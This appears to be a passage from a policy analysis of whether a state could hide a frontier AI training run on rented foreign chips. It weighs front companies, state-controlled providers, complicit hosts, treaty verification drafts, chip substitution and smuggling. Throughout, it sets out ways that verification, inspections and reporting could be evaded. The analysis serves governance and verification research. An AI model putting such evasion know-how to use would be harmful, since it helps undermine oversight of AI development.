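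All four premises therefore hold here if the program has to hide the training run itself. The argument they support is much weaker when the customer hides only the run's purpose. A commercial developer could lawfully rent chips in Ohio under its own name, train a chatbot and later give the weights to a ministry in its home country. The provider would have nothing to report. This isn't strictly a covert program, because nobody hides the run, but that would do little to reassure an American official worried about military AI.

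### A small provider that needs American chips

A cluster of 14,300 B200s would draw about 25 megawatts, and a customer renting it from a regional provider in Malaysia or Thailand would probably be that provider's largest. The provider's engineers would almost certainly notice a training run of that size, but they would have little reason to object to it.

The people with reason to act are mostly outside the company: chip sellers, lenders, the host government and BIS. They have been effective since the November rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled. But that pressure mostly affected business with customers known to be Chinese, and a secret program would presumably not sign up as a Chinese customer.

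Customer checks are a weaker defence against a front company. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten ways of checking who has chips and what they do with them. They rate thorough customer checks "medium" for effectiveness, and note that these work before a sale but can't monitor a customer afterwards. They rate comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business "low", because a capable adversary can set up or buy a company whose business fits. BIS can't make up for this by itself. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be short of resources even if Congress approves the request.

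A secret program's chance of going unnoticed on rented chips depends on how long it needs them. A single 90-day run for an ordinary-looking customer could easily end before anyone who would object hears of it. A program that needs the chips for three years is more likely to be discovered, because the provider will want new loans and new chips in that time, and each lender or seller may ask who the large customer is.

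### A provider the state secretly controls

If the state running the secret program also controls the cloud provider through intermediaries, the provider will see everything the program does on its chips but won't report it. The provider will also fill in the program's identification papers itself, so customer identity checks offer no protection.

A state that controls the cloud provider is in effect buying chips abroad in someone else's name more than renting them. If the provider's ultimate parent is in China, suppliers have needed a US licence to sell it those chips since 2023. The program is most at risk of exposure when the provider acquires its chips, because that involves honest outsiders.

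Large purchases leave traces. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that works from trade and company records, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025. It describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Nobody has shown that the Chinese state controlled Megaspeed, and the company denies wrongdoing. But C4ADS found all this without the power to demand documents, so a state could not count on a front company of that size escaping attention.

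Scrutiny may come too late to stop a secret program. The US investigation into Megaspeed began at least 22 months before the company was blacklisted, which is long enough for seven consecutive 90-day training runs. Megaspeed lost its direct supply from Nvidia during that time, but a program that already had its chips could have continued.

Inspections are less reliable when the inspected company is complicit. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used dummy servers in place of machines that had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works. This check would confirm that the chips are in the building, which is what export inspectors mainly want to know, but it wouldn't show whose jobs the chips are running.

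The provider does not want to cut off the program, so the third premise holds only because suppliers, landlords and governments can still cut it off. For one run, this arrangement may be better than renting from a stranger. Over several years, it carries both the exposure of a rental and the legal risk of an illegal purchase.

### A host state that protects the program

A host government might know about the program and support it, perhaps in return for access to the model. It would then keep local officials from asking questions, and the provider would have no reason to refuse the customer.

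Foreign governments would still find the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, and this cluster would draw two and a half times that. But the images would not show who uses the building, and the country may have dozens of other data centers. To identify the user, an intelligence agency needs an employee who talks, an intercepted message or a bank record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the use of human sources as feasible within a year. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, but say their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

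A host's refusal to admit inspectors would be weak evidence of a secret program. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the strongest forms of monitoring also provoke the strongest objections about privacy and sovereignty, and that better engineering can't remove those objections. Some countries already suspect "AI protectionism". A host with nothing to hide might well refuse inspectors on these grounds, so a host that is hiding something could credibly give the same reasons.

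The United States could respond by refusing to sell the host any more chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that pass safety inspections. Malaysia took one day to advise its data centers to drop the companies Washington had blacklisted, which suggests that most hosts would take the threat seriously. Tan says hosts might turn to Chinese chips instead, but notes that China has few to export for now. Even if the United States stopped selling chips to the host, those already installed would keep running.

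The fourth premise fails in this case. The program needs help from both its provider and its host country, so it doesn't have to hide from them. But it could end if the host country's government changed or withdrew its support. The host can also shut the program down at any time, and may be able to copy the model unless encryption prevents it.

Countries other than China could also run secret programs, and large countries could host them. For example, if the United States signed a treaty limiting AI and then broke it in secret, a large American cloud company would be a natural place to do the work. Such a company is a very risky host for a program hiding from the US government, but it might be quite safe if the government itself were hiding the program from inspectors.

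### An agreement that makes every host report

No treaty yet requires host states to report on rented chips, but researchers have drafted rules in some detail. The fullest text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft:

- Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s has to be in a facility that the host has declared to an international technical body.
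- Each state files a register of these chips within 120 days, with their locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- States give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval.
- Inspectors continuously verify what the chips are doing. They may use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to check that the declarations are true.
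- Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden, and runs above 10²² FLOP need approval and monitoring.

The register lists chips but not customers. This gap is smaller than it seems, because the ban on a run applies no matter who pays for it. Other proposals do cover customers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals in which cloud providers report how much compute each developer uses, flag customers that fit a high-risk profile and turn away developers without a licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines customer checks with a worldwide chip registry and records of each chip's successive owners. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include reports on compute use.

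Avellar and Grunewald describe what such a report might contain. The provider would calculate the total FLOP for each large customer, compare it with the chip-hours on the customer's bills, and submit the results twice a year. They designed this for export controls but think it could also help monitor a treaty. Unlike on-site inspections, though, reports twice a year are too slow to stop our program, because it could start its run just after one report and finish about three months before the next.

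Splitting the run among providers would be hard under the strictest limits. The program would need more than 100 clusters to keep each share of a 10²⁶ FLOP run below 10²⁴ FLOP, and more than 10,000 to avoid needing approval at all. Avellar and Grunewald want providers to share information to catch customers who split their work, as banks do to detect fraud.

Other drafts are far more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit total training compute. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP and start regulation at 10²⁵. Both also limit computing speed, one to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and the other to 10²⁰. Our program's 14,300 B200s can reach about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so a developer with a licence could use them legally under the looser speed limit. Under the tighter one, it would have to use less than a third as many chips and take more than nine months. It would need secrecy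 only if it expected to be refused a licence, was in a hurry or did not want rivals to know.

The argument against renting is strongest under a strict agreement with inspectors on site. Inspectors can recognise a secret run and report it without the provider's cooperation, and the coalition behind them exists to stop such runs. Even a state outside the agreement would gain little by renting chips in member states. Scher and colleagues would allow this only under the same monitoring, and they suggest a complete ban as a stricter option.

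All this assumes that the monitoring works. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both chips' built-in security features and devices attached to chips until research on these safeguards makes substantial progress. A host that protects the program could also file false reports, but it would have to deceive inspectors at the machines, which is harder than ignoring letters from a foreign government.

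Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to be confident that no member is running a secret project on them, especially if the member's government undermines its own chip count. Scher's later catalogue of 28 verification methods groups those for finding covert projects separately from those for checking declared chips.

### Renting for ordinary work

A state could also use rented chips to help a secret program without running any of the program on them. Its companies would rent chips abroad under their own names, tell the provider truthfully what they were doing, and move ordinary work there, such as answering foreign users' questions or testing small models. The state would then use the chips this freed at home for the secret program.

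The arithmetic is simple:

chips available for secret work = domestic chips + rented chips − chips needed for ordinary work

Suppose a state has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at home, of which 90,000 are in use. The program needs 14,300 B200s, equivalent to about 32,500 H100s, but the state has only 10,000 to spare. If its companies rent 9,900 B200s abroad and move ordinary work onto them, that frees the equivalent of another 22,500 H100s at home, which is enough to run the program.

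In this case the rented chips run only innocent work, such as a chatbot, while the secret program runs on the state's other chips. The provider can see the work, identify the customer correctly and cut the customer off. Doing so would interrupt the chatbot but leave the secret run going, although the state would then have to decide which of the two should get its remaining chips. The first three premises can therefore all be true of the rented chips without exposing the secret program. The fourth doesn't apply, because the program isn't running on the rented chips.

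The argument's only conclusion is that rented chips are a bad place to run a covert program. A government that accepted this might allow rentals for harmless purposes, monitor them closely, and believe it had dealt with the risk, even though a covert program would more likely run on chips it wasn't monitoring.

No public evidence shows that any state has run a secret program on rented chips, and the verification proposals don't discuss the possibility directly. It is an inference from the fact that one chip can often substitute for another. Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to discussing it when they warn that inspectors who can't find hidden facilities will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

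#### How much would it help?

For a state with few chips, substitution could determine whether a secret program is possible. It matters less for China, which has roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents at home if IAPS's figures on remote use are right. The program would need about 3% of those, and Beijing could take that many by delaying some other work. Renting would make the program cheaper and less disruptive, and perhaps less noticeable, since no company would suddenly lose a large cluster without explanation.

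Renting chips abroad also wouldn't free an equal number at home for a secret program. Private data on Chinese users can't leave China, so some of the work has to stay. Companies own most of the chips, so the state would have to get hold of them. The program would need chips that are in one place and good at training, and those freed by moving chatbots abroad may be neither. Chinese companies that rent have mostly done the reverse, training models abroad and running the finished ones at home.

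That may be changing. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training their models at home and running them overseas. This division of work would also suit a secret program, though there are good commercial reasons for it and it doesn't suggest that anyone is planning one.

Under the exemption for recommender systems, ByteDance could rent chips in Malaysia for its recommender and train a language model on the chips in China that the recommender would have used. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it designed the rule to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. If the goal is to restrict China's total computing power, the size of a rental matters more than its purpose.

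#### Who could notice?

The provider can't detect this kind of support because it sees only the work done on its rented chips. Detecting it would require counting the state's domestic chips and working out what each large cluster was doing. Foreign intelligence agencies can attempt this, but a gap between a country's chips and its known AI work has many possible explanations, such as idle machines.

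A treaty with inspections at home would help much more, because inspectors could see what the freed chips were doing. The state would then need a site the inspectors didn't know about or couldn't examine properly. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, and our program would need 32,500. They stress that the upper end would be difficult to hide and that there is little research on concealment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security and relies more on automated checks there. This may be necessary to get a treaty signed, but those facilities would include military data centers, the obvious place for a secret program.

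### Rented, smuggled and domestic chips

It is very uncertain how much computing a program could get from smuggled chips. C4ADS used public records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the same price per chip, those shipments would contain fewer than 450 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, but the trade would have to be more than 60 times as large as it found to supply our program.

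SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would be more than 1.1 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's data attribute roughly that many AI chips of all kinds to China. Unless nearly all of China's AI chips are restricted Nvidia ones, SemiAnalysis must be counting later shipments or finding chips that Epoch AI misses.

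The table compares the three sources for a program of this size. The entries on speed and outsiders are judgments based on how each route works.

| | Rented abroad | Smuggled | Domestic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick if a provider has enough connected chips; otherwise months | Slow and unpredictable, since chips may arrive in many small lots | Immediate for installed chips; new ones depend on factory output |
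| Scale | 15,000 B200s in one known contract | About 500 chips traced in public records; possibly over a million | About 1.1 million H100 equivalents in China, implied by IAPS's figures |
| Outsiders who know | Provider, and often a landlord, lenders and chip sellers | Brokers and shippers, who need not know what the chips are for | Few, and probably no foreigners |
| Exposure to cutoff | High once someone decides to act | Low for chips already running, but repairs are difficult | Low for installed chips; export controls can limit new production |

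A state with enough domestic chips has little reason to run a secret program anywhere else. Renting is most attractive to a state or company that has money but few chips and needs more soon. Smuggled chips take longer to acquire than rented ones but are more secure afterwards, because no provider can switch them off.

Location checks may make smuggling chips riskier. Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to respond to a trusted server, and it will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The proposed Chip Security Act, which passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026, would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the technique highly but think it could be evaded.

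### Where the work goes when renting ends

If restricted companies can't rent abroad, they may do the same work where American officials learn less about it. There was some evidence of such a move in the first weeks after the November rule, when Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began shifting money to Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis also expects more training to happen in China.

But the shift was under way before the rule. In September Alibaba announced its Zhenwu V900 chip, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. According to the Associated Press, the company's capital spending rose 60% in the quarter that ended that month, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), largely for AI infrastructure. The rule may still speed up Alibaba's chip development and spending.

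There is also evidence that much of the work has no good alternative to overseas chips. Companies including a major Chinese cloud provider and smaller AI developers considered reserving overseas capacity in the rush before the rule, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). They would have had less reason to hurry if they had equally good chips at home. Tencent expects its next models to be late, and part of the $12.58 billion in lost or postponed cloud business probably represents computing that nobody will do elsewhere this year.

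All of this concerns commercial work, which nobody was hiding. If Alibaba trains its next model in Inner Mongolia instead of Johor, foreigners will know less about it, but that won't make it a secret program. No public evidence shows whether the rule has pushed a secret program off rented chips, and there may never have been one on them.

The effects of closing the route on secret work therefore have to be inferred, and they point in opposite directions. A program that would have risked renting now has to use smuggled or domestic chips, where fewer outsiders can notice it. But companies that can no longer rent abroad will want to run their ordinary work at home. If China lost all the remote capacity that IAPS described, its domestic chips would have to take on up to 60% more work, or companies would have to do less. A secret program would then compete for scarcer chips. A government that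 put the program first could still give it enough chips, so for a country as large as China the main result might be slower commercial development.

As long as no treaty lets inspectors into a country's data centers, an ordinary guarded building would be enough to hide the program, so it would not need an exotic site such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers it unclear whether seabed data centers, which others have suggested as a way to evade a treaty, could work at frontier scale.

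BIS could still see some of what Chinese developers do if it approved rentals on condition that providers report each customer's compute use, much as Avellar and Grunewald propose. But it would have to accept that customers could move work to rented chips and use their own chips for other work. For example, if BIS licensed a Chinese company to do drug discovery on 5,000 B200s in Thailand, it would get regular reports on those chips, but not on the chips this freed in China.
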